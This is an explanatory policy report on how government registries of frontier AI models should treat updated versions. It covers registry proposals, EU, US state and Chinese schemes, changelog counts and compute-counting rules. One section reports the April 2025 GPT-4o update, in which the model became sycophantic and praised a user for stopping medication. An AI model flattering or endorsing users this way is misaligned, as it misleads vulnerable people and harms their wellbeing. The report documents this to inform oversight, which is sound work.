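# When a changed frontier AI model needs a new entry in a government registry

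## What government registries of AI models list

A government registry of AI models is a list that a public authority builds from information developers must supply. Other industries have long had such lists, as McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Model Registries*, a proposal for national registries. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps registers of drugs, medical devices and food facilities, and companies in the European Union (EU) register the chemicals they make or import in amounts above one tonne a year. AI registries cover frontier models, which are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time. Laws usually define these models by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) used in training. The threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU and 10²⁶ in California and New York, according to *What Are Frontier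 AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way.

Each listed model has an entry with its own record and duties. A filing is anything a developer submits to the authority. Some filings open an entry, and a filing that only changes an existing entry is an amendment. The trigger is the event or measured change that obliges the developer to file. Developers keep changing frontier models after release, so a registry needs a trigger that distinguishes a new model from an update to a listed one, and it is not obvious where to set it.

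Other lists have similar names. Convergence Analysis, a research group on AI policy, points out that engineers use "model registry" for a private database in which a company stores its trained models and compares training runs. Companies use these databases for version control, and no authority sees them. Some cities list the AI tools their own departments use. New York City has done so since a 2019 mayoral order, recording each tool's agency, purpose and the date it came into use. Helsinki also has an AI register. The EU's database of "high-risk" AI systems also lists systems according to their use, in fields such as education or law enforcement. Because these lists are based on use, a single frontier model could underlie a dozen entries or none.

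### What an entry would hold

McKernon and colleagues give four reasons for governments to keep a registry of frontier models. Officials could follow what the leading models can do and identify which models a given rule applies to. Legislators could later attach new rules to particular classes of listed model, and the civil service would have to hire and train people who understand the technology. Under their proposal, developers would report information that they mostly already have before giving the public access to a model, but they would not need a licence or other approval.

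Their example thresholds would have left out every model deployed before January 2024. A model would qualify if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) or on at least 10¹⁴ tokens (fragments of words or other data), or if it uses at least 10¹² parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) while running. The compute threshold drops to 10²³ FLOP if the training data come mainly from a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if someone has shown that the model makes work in such a field easier.

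An entry begins with the developer's legal name and contacts, a unique name for each version, and whether that version is on the market or withdrawn. Then come the technical items:

- the number of parameters, and how much of the model the public can download;
- training compute, with all retraining and later tuning included;
- the amount and type of training data, though not its source;
- a general description of the architecture and the hardware;
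- how the developer protects the model against theft;
- test results, the model's functions, and how the developer watches it after deployment.

These items go out of date at different rates. The original training data stay the same, but the compute total grows with each round of tuning, and test results apply only to the version tested.

### Why "the same model" has no natural boundary

A developer trains a model's weights, also called parameters, which are a very large set of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. During pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. This gives the model its general abilities. At this stage, the model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant.

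Post-training covers all later training of the same model. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. McKernon and colleagues note that these stages typically take far less compute than the initial training but can change behaviour disproportionately; reinforcement learning on human ratings turned the text-completing GPT-3 into the conversational ChatGPT. A developer can also return to any saved set of weights and tune it differently, so one pre-training run may produce a chatbot, a programming assistant and a research prototype.

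Neither identical weights nor a shared pre-training run is a workable test of whether two models are the same. Under the first test, every hour of tuning would make a new model. The second would treat GPT-3 and ChatGPT as one model, so a regulator who had tested GPT-3 would not learn from the registry that ChatGPT had been released.

Distillation creates the opposite problem. A developer trains one model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the outputs of another. The smaller model learns to do much of what the larger one can, even though the two may share no weights and differ in size by a factor of ten. A rule based on the pre-training run would treat them as unrelated models.

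A developer can also change what a model does without changing its weights. It may rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message, or give the model a web browser and a way to run code. Sexton describes "harnesses" that connect a model to a computer and let it carry out tasks there, such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, and he expects that model-level rules will not cover these systems. It is debatable whether they belong in a registry of models, but an office worried about cyberattacks will want to know whether a listed model can now operate a computer.

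A model's name does little to identify it. A product name often refers to whichever version the developer is currently serving. One name can also cover very different models. GPT-3 was a set of eight models when OpenAI published it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues count at least fifty models that could be called GPT-3 by 2024.

### How the 2024 proposal handles updates

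They borrow their answer from drug registration. The FDA lets a company register medicines together when they share an active ingredient and differ only in dose. In the same way, a developer could place a new version of a model in a "family" already on the registry. If the version exceeds the family's most capable member by some margin, with 20% as the example, in size, total compute, amount of data or a test of a specific dangerous ability, the developer submits the full set of information again. Below the margin it reports the new version's name and no more. Two years after the family's first registration, new versions must start a new family, because better algorithms make a model of the same size more capable over time. (Elsewhere in the proposal the example of a time limit is three years.)

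Developers would also confirm or correct their information twice a year, whether or not anything had changed. McKernon and colleagues thought that quarterly reports, which the US Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed in September 2024, would be a constant burden with little benefit, and that a yearly report would be out of date before the next one came.

If a registry lists models by family, a developer could game it by putting all its models into one family. Under the proposed remedy, every model in a family carries the duties of the most capable one and meets the same security requirements, so hiding a powerful model among weak ones makes the weak ones more expensive. This seems a good safeguard, and it doesn't require an inspector.

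The margin is less convincing. McKernon and colleagues measure it from the previous most capable version. If that baseline moves up with every update, a developer can grow a model by 19% four times, doubling it, without ever having to make a full submission. Measuring from the last version with a full submission would close this gap. Reporting error also matters, since the proposal lets developers be off by 10% on compute. If the old version took 100 units and the developer reported 110, and the new one took 120 and the developer reported 108, a true rise of 20% would look like a small fall. The larger difficulty, which McKernon and colleagues concede, is that reliable tests of dangerous abilities did not exist when they wrote, so size, compute and data had to stand in for ability. The step from GPT-3 to ChatGPT barely shows on those measures.

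### The schemes at the end of 2026

None of the main schemes in force or nearly in force follows this design, and few are called registries. The table describes them as of December 2026, except that the account of China's filing duty dates from 2024.

| Scheme | Who files | With whom | Public or not | What starts the duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | The model's developer | European Commission | Notification no; the Act provides for a public list of models | Reaching or foreseeing 10²⁵ FLOP |
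| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Own website; the Office of Emergency Services has oversight | Yes | Deploying a new or substantially modified model |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Frontier developers; large ones also file a disclosure statement | Own website; the statement goes to a state office | Report yes; the state's public list names developers only | Report: as in California. Statement: being a large developer active in the state |
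| China, algorithm registry | Providers of algorithms able to sway or mobilise the public, generative AI included | Cyberspace Administration of China | Lists of filed algorithms are public | Publication; ten days to file |
| US federal framework | Developers who volunteer | Federal agencies, the National Security Agency among them | No | Designation as a "covered frontier model" |

The EU scheme comes closest to a registry of models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), says a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission and must explain how it estimated the compute. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of the models concerned.

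In California and New York, developers publish a transparency report about the model on their own websites instead of filing it with the government. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' reports as identical. New York also requires what officials call registration for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the state opened a portal on November 10, 2026, and that these developers must register there by January 1. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the items the statute requires, which are company names, addresses, owners and contact persons, but not models. The state will publish a list of the companies. Illinois will follow at the start of 2027 with a similar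 law that adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

The federal framework is based on an executive order of June 2, 2026, and covers models according to their results on a classified test of cyber abilities. The White House finalized the framework in August but still had not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how it treats an updated model.

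### What follows from calling a change "new"

Most of the work for developers is testing and documentation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer that deploys a new or substantially modified model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may include these summaries in a model card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a release, so the extra paperwork is modest for a company that would have run the tests anyway. In the EU, developers of models above 10²⁵ FLOP must evaluate them, mitigate risks, maintain cybersecurity and report incidents, and these duties continue through later changes to the model.

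Fewer rules require developers to wait before release. New York accepts a report published on the day of deployment. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, the federal framework asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model before releasing it to other trusted partners. If every monthly update counted as a new model under this framework and agencies used the full 30 days, a developer would always have one version waiting, and safety fixes would be delayed too.

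So far, fees have little bearing on whether a changed model needs a new entry. New York divides the running costs of its office among large developers, charging each company rather than each model. Misclassifying a changed model could cost far more, since a large developer that fails to publish a required report risks a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. McKernon and colleagues also propose requiring business customers to check that a model is registered before using it. Under that rule, a developer could lose buyers for a version it wrongly treated as an update.

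A trigger can therefore fail by missing a change that matters. If a developer tunes a model or gives it new tools, the model's dangerous abilities can grow without triggering a new filing. The existing entry still looks complete, but its test results are for a version no longer in use. Officials who rely on that entry may be worse off than if the model had no entry and they knew it.

A registry can also fail in the opposite way, by flooding the regulator with changes that do not matter. The main worry, at least for now, is the number of versions rather than the number of models. Sexton cites counts by the research group Epoch AI in which at least 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025 and only a handful had passed 10²⁶. If a registry had treated each of the fifty GPT-3 variants as new and required an entry under each of the eleven headings that McKernon and colleagues propose, that one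 product line would have produced 550 items to read. They warn that such demands can slow development and, at worst, discourage developers from complying. A stricter margin on the same measure only exchanges one failure for the other, so avoiding both depends largely on whether the measure tracks the changes that matter.

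## How frontier models change after release, and how often

Developers announce changes to their models in changelogs, which are dated lists of product updates. They write these lists for customers and choose what to include. Changelogs are still the closest thing to a public record of how quickly a registry entry would go out of date.

The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, analysed 143 changelogs from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, covering October 2023 to January 2025, in *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. The companies averaged a little under two changelogs each per month. New models were much rarer, with only a handful from the leading developers in 2024.

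The researchers sorted the updates into eight types, or "archetypes", and matched each with the sources of "systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. The EU uses this phrase for harm that can spread through a whole society, and it counts a model's reach among the causes as well as its abilities. On this basis, 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk because they added features, improved capabilities or widened deployment. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security.

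The 61.1% figure combines changes to models with changes to their audience, which a registry should keep apart. The Future Society wants a full risk assessment for any update that expands what a model can do or where people can use it, and its examples include web search for Mistral's chatbot and the launch of the Gemini app on iPhones. Web search gives a model new information to work with, but the iPhone app only gives more people access to the same model, so testing that model again would probably find little new. The percentages also don't match whole numbers of changelogs (87 out of 143 is 60.8%, and 88 is 61.5%), so presumably some changelogs held several updates or the researchers left some out.

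The sorting depends on the researchers' own judgement of what a type of update could do. It is decent evidence that developers mostly describe their updates as additions and rarely as safety fixes. It can't be used to count the updates that made a model more dangerous, since that would require testing each version before and after the change. It may also understate safety work, if developers include it in general updates without mentioning it.

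The researchers also compared updated models with their first releases on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. The updated models' accuracy was on average 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. A model that first scored 50% on the graduate-level questions would later score about 55% if these are relative increases, or about 60% if they are percentage points. Either way, a registry entry that kept the original scores would be well out of date on mathematics. The averages do not show whether the gains came from one large update or a series of small ones, each of which could stay under a margin like the one McKernon and colleagues propose.

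### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update can do harm without raising a model's scores on such benchmarks. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it had offered in ChatGPT since May 2024, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing what they said. The Future Society cites a CNN report of one user who told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and going through a spiritual awakening. The model answered, "I am so proud of you." According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

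OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update's training in unusual detail. OpenAI had put the model through new post-training, which ends with reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These are separate scores for qualities such as correctness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. For this update, OpenAI combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and in an early assessment OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

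The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. It also did well on the safety tests, but those dealt mostly with harm done by malicious users, so a model that was too agreeable to ordinary users could pass them. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got it seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

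OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, which it says removed much of the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, so even if the change had counted as a new model under the EU's two-week rule, the notification could have arrived after OpenAI had withdrawn the update.

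OpenAI published very little at the time. The April 25 entry in its *Model Release Notes* mentions better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive, but not the new thumbs-up reward signal. The April 29 entry reports the reversal. OpenAI later conceded that its notes had lacked information and that it had not actively announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It publishes system cards, its public documents on safety testing, for "big new launches", and this update was not one. OpenAI published a detailed account on May 2 because the update had failed. If the failure had gone unnoticed, outsiders would probably never have heard about the thumbs-up signal.

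The new version had no new name because OpenAI treated it as routine work on an existing product. OpenAI calls such releases "mainline updates" and had made five major ones since May 2024, all still called GPT-4o. The size of a change does not seem to decide whether the model gets a new name. In January 2025, OpenAI moved the cutoff of the model's training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and reported higher scores on several benchmarks. The programmer Simon Willison called the March 2025 version a significant upgrade. He noted in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* (2025) that it had gone straight to second place on LM Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and that OpenAI's release notes were then a single tweet.

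Software companies that build on OpenAI's models had slightly better information. They use an application programming interface (API), where a model's developer can give each snapshot, or saved version, its own dated identifier. But OpenAI first offered the March version in the API as "chatgpt-4o-latest", a label that moves to the newest snapshot, and promised a dated version within weeks. McKernon and colleagues propose a unique name for every version, which would deal with this particular problem with little effort.

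OpenAI promised after the rollback that it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its record since then is mixed. In June 2025 it withdrew a snapshot of another model, o4-mini, that it had deployed less than a week earlier, because its monitoring tools had detected more flagged content. Its release notes have no entry for that deployment. They do have entries for updates to GPT-5.2 Instant, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant between February and May 2026, but none of the three explains known limitations, and one is a single sentence about tone and phrasing.

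### Release notes in 2025 and 2026

The Future Society's data end in January 2025. The table gives a rough count for January 1, 2025 to August 18, 2026, based on OpenAI's notes and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. It counts entries for OpenAI and dates for Anthropic, because Anthropic groups each day's releases together.

| Type of change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| New model name | 16 | 14 |
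| New version under an old name, or return to an earlier one | 10 | 0 |
| Tools, settings, access or safeguards only | 5 | at least 11 |
| Retirement of a model, or notice of it | 4 | 13 |

OpenAI's other four entries cover changes to its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Anthropic's other dates mostly concern software libraries, billing and account administration. Anthropic's figure of at least 11 includes new or upgraded tools and changes in how much text a model can take in at once or who may use it. The figure would be higher if it included Anthropic's services for running AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps).

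OpenAI's notes mainly cover models in ChatGPT, while Anthropic's cover its developer platform and leave its chat apps to a separate list. The count of new names from OpenAI's notes is too low because the notes have no launch entries for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which appear only when OpenAI updates or retires them.

Anthropic's count is zero mostly because of how it names models. It last upgraded a model without renaming it in October 2024, when it released a second version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 whose API identifier differed from the first version's only in the date. Since then Anthropic has given every new version its own number, even Claude Opus 4.1, which it described as an "incremental update" to Opus 4. OpenAI made several comparable revisions and called them all GPT-4o. A registry that opened an entry for each name would record fewer of OpenAI's updates because OpenAI reuses names.

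Names can also exaggerate a change, because developers sometimes give two names to what is close to one model in ability. OpenAI's o3-pro runs on the same underlying model as o3 but takes longer to answer, and OpenAI refers readers to o3's system card for safety details. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on the same day in November 2026 and describes their capabilities as the same, but only organisations that pass its verification can use Mythos. Headings in release notes are no more reliable. OpenAI used the heading "GPT-5.3 Instant Update" to introduce GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, and almost the same heading thirteen days later for an actual update to that model.

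Anthropic launched models on six dates in 2025 and on thirteen between January 1 and November 9, 2026, or about one every 24 days. Five of those thirteen came after the end of August. OpenAI's recent pace looks similar, although the evidence is thinner. Its API changelog lists gpt-6.1-sol on September 29, 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies OpenAI's announcements, lists GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 18, seven weeks later.

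A regulator could not solve the problem by asking for every changelog, because changelogs include changes that matter to customers but don't affect what a model can do. For example, the two entries for October 29 and 30, 2026 in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* cover larger usage allowances and a way to switch between accounts on a phone.

### A classification of changes

Most of the changes that do matter fall into five classes, according to what the developer alters.

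| Class | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's parameters, through further training or a return to an earlier version | The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and its reversal |
| Safeguards | Refusals, filters, monitoring and the marking of output | Anthropic's watermark on text from three older models, November 2026 |
| Tools and settings | What the model works with while running, such as web search, its system prompt or its thinking time | Browser control for five existing Claude models, August 2026 |
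| Access | Who can use the model, and where | The return of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, July 2026 |
| Modality | The kinds of input and output, such as images or speech | Image input for Claude Haiku 3.5, February 2025 |

An update can belong to several classes and should carry a label for each. In October 2025, OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise signs of distress and respond to them better, which changed both weights and safeguards. The GPT-5.5 Instant update of May 2026 changed the model's style and removed canvas, a workspace for editing text and code, so it belongs under both weights and tools.

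Outsiders often can't tell whether a change altered a model's weights or only its settings. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by editing its system prompt. On February 10, it made the same model "more measured and grounded in tone" through what it called an update. Users would have noticed a change in manner both times. The February change probably involved new weights, but OpenAI's entry about it doesn't confirm this. A registry that treated changes to weights and settings differently would have to rely on the developer's word or on outside tests that detect unannounced changes.

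Changes to tools and settings range from trivial to very large. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a problem at two of its settings, and accidentally did the same at the longest setting in ChatGPT's standard menu. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, more than three weeks later. Tests run before January would have measured a model with more time to think than the one people were using. New tools can instead extend what a model can do. In October 2026, Anthropic let agents on its platform write programs that run many other agents in phases and combine their results, so a model that an office had tested as a single agent could now direct a group.

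Changing who can use a model can change its risk even if the model itself stays the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* for August 7, 2026 describes two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, for approved defenders against cyberattacks. Whether an access change needs a filing probably depends on its direction, since opening a restricted model to the public is more worrying than restricting a public one. Developers' own notes are incomplete even for access changes. Anthropic's notes list the return of access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on July 1, 2026, three weeks after launch, but no earlier entry mentions that customers had lost it.

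Changes to modality overlap with changes to weights, because a model usually needs training before it can handle images or sound. They need a separate class because a developer can train a model for an ability and make it available later. Anthropic released Claude Haiku 3.5 on its API in November 2024 as a text-only model, and less than four months later the model could analyse images under the same name. A registry entry that described it as text-only would then have been wrong, whether or not Anthropic had retrained it.

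The classes record what kind of change a developer made, but a trigger for a new registry entry also needs some measure of the change's size. GPT-4o's January and April 2025 updates both belong to the weights class. The January update added seven months of training data and raised benchmark scores, and nothing in OpenAI's notes suggests that it caused problems. OpenAI described the effects of the April update as subtle but had to withdraw the update.

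## Compute as the trigger

Existing laws measure the size of a model, and sometimes of a change to it, in training compute. Legislators and officials have based three rules on this measure. Under a threshold rule, a model needs an entry once its total training compute passes a fixed amount. Under a one-run rule, each pre-training run gets a single entry, which covers everything the developer later does to the model. Under an added-compute rule, a change makes a new model if it uses enough compute relative to the original training. The same series of updates can require anything from no new entries to one per update, depending on the rule.

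### What developers have to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act, including how to count compute. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission follows them when it enforces the Act.

A developer may count from its hardware or from the model's design. For the hardware method, it multiplies the number of chips (N), the seconds they ran (L), each chip's peak speed (H) and the share of that speed it achieved (U):

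C = N × L × H × U

A hundred thousand chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed, need about 23 days to reach 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the design method, the developer uses the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

This approximation works for large "dense" language models, in which every parameter is used to process every token. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, it gives 8.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

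The arithmetic is easy. Deciding what belongs in the total is harder, because developers spend compute on much besides the main run. The Commission's general rule is that they should include everything that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives these examples for models near or above the EU threshold:

| Include | Leave out |
|---|---|
| All training that changes the model's weights | Tests and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) |
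| Generating private synthetic data, discarded samples too | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Earlier training of any weights the developer merges or reuses | Training the larger model from which a smaller one learns by distillation |
| | Training helper models, such as the reward models that score answers |
| | Experiments that only teach the staff something |

The list does not name reinforcement learning, but the general rule clearly covers it. Much of its compute can go into generating answers, many of which contribute little to training. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data suggests that the compute for all of these answers counts, since a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must include the compute for all 100. Oddly, the exception for public data could in principle let a developer reduce its total by publishing the data it had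 generated.

A developer need only estimate compute to within 30%, in its own best judgement. If it reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the true figure could be from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the upper end of that range is over the EU's threshold. The Commission allows this margin because developers often have to make the estimate before training finishes.

### Crossing a fixed total

The AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. In California and New York, a model becomes a frontier model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under California's SB 53, the total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer applies to an earlier model. New York also counts later training.

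Suppose a developer releases a model pre-trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the state threshold. A year later, the developer adds 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning. This brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and makes the model a frontier model in both states. If the states counted only pre-training, the model would have stayed below the threshold no matter how much the developer trained it afterward.

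A model can cross the threshold during training that changes little of importance. If the developer splits the reinforcement learning into two equal rounds, the total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ after the first and 1.1 × 10²⁶ after the second. Only the second round crosses the threshold, even if the first taught the model to find security holes in software and the second improved its table formatting.

In the EU, the same model passed the threshold during pre-training, and reaching 10²⁶ has no further effect. A fixed threshold can bring a model under the rules only once, so the developer can then double the compute or add to it every month without crossing another threshold. This is a serious limitation for a registry of frontier models, since most of them are by definition already above the threshold. California and New York cover later versions with the phrase "substantially modified", which applies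 to deployment, not to the compute total.

It is not certain whether compute spent after release counts in the EU. One of the AI Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede the articles) describes the compute total as covering work to enhance a model "prior to deployment". But the Commission tells developers whose models are below 10²⁵ to keep tracking the total throughout the model's life, and to notify it if the total passes that threshold. A developer that released a model at 9 × 10²⁴ and later added 2 × 10²⁴ would be unwise to rely on the recital as a reason not to notify.

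The thresholds can also change. The European Commission has a lower threshold, above which it normally treats a model as general-purpose. Its April 2025 consultation paper, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, put that threshold at 10²² FLOP. By July the Commission had raised it to 10²³, explaining that several of its April examples were research models from academic groups and non-profits, which it no longer considered representative. The tenfold increase affects a great many small models. The 10²⁵ threshold did not change, but the Act gives the Commission power to adjust it as algorithms and hardware improve.

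### One pre-training run, one model

Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's July guidelines, a model's "lifecycle" begins at the start of its large pre-training run. Anything the original developer, or a contractor acting on its behalf, then does to the model before or after release belongs to the same lifecycle and does not create a new model.

OpenAI's five major updates to GPT-4o between May 2024 and April 2025, and the version it restored after the sycophancy episode, would therefore count as one model if they all came from one pre-training run. If a developer tunes one pre-trained model into a chatbot and a programming assistant, the two products share an entry even if they are sold under separate names. Outsiders cannot easily check this because developers rarely announce which products come from the same run.

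The European Commission says it chose a broad meaning for "model" because it is hard to tell when one model ends and another begins. Developers work iteratively and use techniques such as distillation, merging the weights of several models, and quantisation (storing weights at lower numerical precision to save memory). The Commission had already said in an earlier set of answers that different stages of development are not different models.

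Lawyers differ on how to read the result. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the changes, states that later work by the original developer is "never a new model". Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) also treats the pre-training run as the central concept. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) is more cautious and encourages original developers and their customers to consider whether a significant change has produced a new model.

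Paragraph 23 supports Orrick's reading because its wording leaves no room for a significance test when the original developer makes the change. Another recital in the Act fits that reading less well because it says models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models" without specifying who modifies them. A court could give that sentence more weight than the Commission has.

The rule stops developers from opening or avoiding entries through their choice of names, and it spares the regulator from judging whether each update is important. It also leaves the duties attached to the original entry in place. Even without a new entry, the developer must keep its technical documentation up to date and report some updates to the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

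The phrase "large pre-training run" is ambiguous. If a developer trains its old weights on as many new tokens as it used the first time, this looks like a second pre-training run, and the Commission wrote in April that another large pre-training run by the same developer makes a distinct model. But it also looks like development "downstream" of the first run, which paragraph 23 assigns to the existing model. Under the counting instructions, the developer adds the old compute to the new, but this doesn't settle which description applies. A developer that prefers one long entry to several short ones has a reason to keep training its old weights instead of starting from scratch.

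### How notification works

The two-week deadline runs from when the model passes 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer learns that it will. The developer can learn this before training begins. Developers plan large runs and allocate chips to them in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the cumulative compute before the run starts.

If the estimate is over the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission, giving the estimate in FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, and explaining the method behind it, including any approximations. If the estimate is under the threshold, the developer files nothing but tracks its actual and expected compute during and after training.

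In April, the Commission asked developers to estimate only pre-training compute, because it assumed that pre-training still made up the vast majority of the total and that developers might not know the rest in advance. In July, it changed this to the cumulative amount. A developer planning 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning would not have had to give notice at the start under the April approach, because pre-training alone is below the threshold. Under the July approach it would have to, because the planned total is 1.2 × 10²⁵.

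The developer can argue in its notification that its model should be an exception and escape classification. It might use actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model will not match the most advanced models. The developer bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safeguards it has built or plans to build. Its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

If the Commission accepts, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially. An update that makes such a model much more capable could therefore require a second notification, while the same update to a model that the Commission classified in the ordinary way would not.

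A compute trigger can produce filings that don't match the models in use. Suppose one developer notifies the Commission of a planned run for the European market, gets poor results and abandons the model. The Commission then has a filing about a model no customer will ever use. Another developer notifies the Commission of one run, releases the model and updates it every month for two years. This developer has also filed only once, and the filing gives the compute estimate for the model as it was 24 updates ago.

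Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, which gives them a stronger reason to get notifications right. It can also classify a model itself if the developer fails to notify. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers of general-purpose models on August 24. The office can use these requests to question a compute figure, but it has to suspect the figure first.

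### The one-third rule for other companies

A different test applies when someone other than the original developer modifies a model. A bank might fine-tune a model whose weights are public, or a software company might continue training one to make it better at programming. The European Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

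Training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (C ≈ 6 × P × D), so training a large model on a given set of documents takes more compute than training a small one. A fixed compute threshold would therefore make it easier to become the provider of a large model for the same work. With a threshold set as a fraction of the original model's training compute, the parameters roughly cancel out, and the test compares amounts of data. To become the provider of a model trained on 27 trillion tokens, a modifier would need to train it on more than a third as many, or 9 trillion. A fine-tuning set of 10 billion tokens is one 900th of that.

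The European Commission concedes that few modifications may meet the test at present and describes the test as forward-looking. In its published answers to questions about the guidelines, it says modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission replaces it with the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and the limit for modifications is a third of it, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model actually took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a limit based on the true figure would be about 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's secrecy therefore means that the modifier can become a provider after using a twentieth of the compute that would otherwise be required.

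A modifier that exceeds the compute limit when changing a model without systemic risk has to document only its own changes and the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the corresponding duties. These notifications can lead to new registry entries even when no one has pre-trained a new model.

The July section on modifiers also omits a second test that the Commission proposed in April. Under that test, a modifier would take on the duties for systemic risk if the original model was below 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification brought the total above it. The omission leaves a gap for original models between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. For example, if a modifier adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the addition is only 22% of the original, so the modifier is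 not a provider under the indicative criterion. The original developer never passed the threshold and may not know about the modification.

### The same rule for original developers, and why it went

In April 2025 the European Commission planned to apply a one-third test to original developers as well. It distinguished "distinct models" from "model versions". Later work by the same company would produce a distinct model with systemic risk if it significantly changed that risk. The Commission would presume such a change when the work used more than a third of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Any other model from the same pre-training run would be a version.

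This threshold was a third of a fixed amount of compute, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that is 1.7% of the original compute, so the threshold would have been much stricter than one set at a third of the original compute. A developer could hardly have run a large reinforcement learning programme without creating a distinct model.

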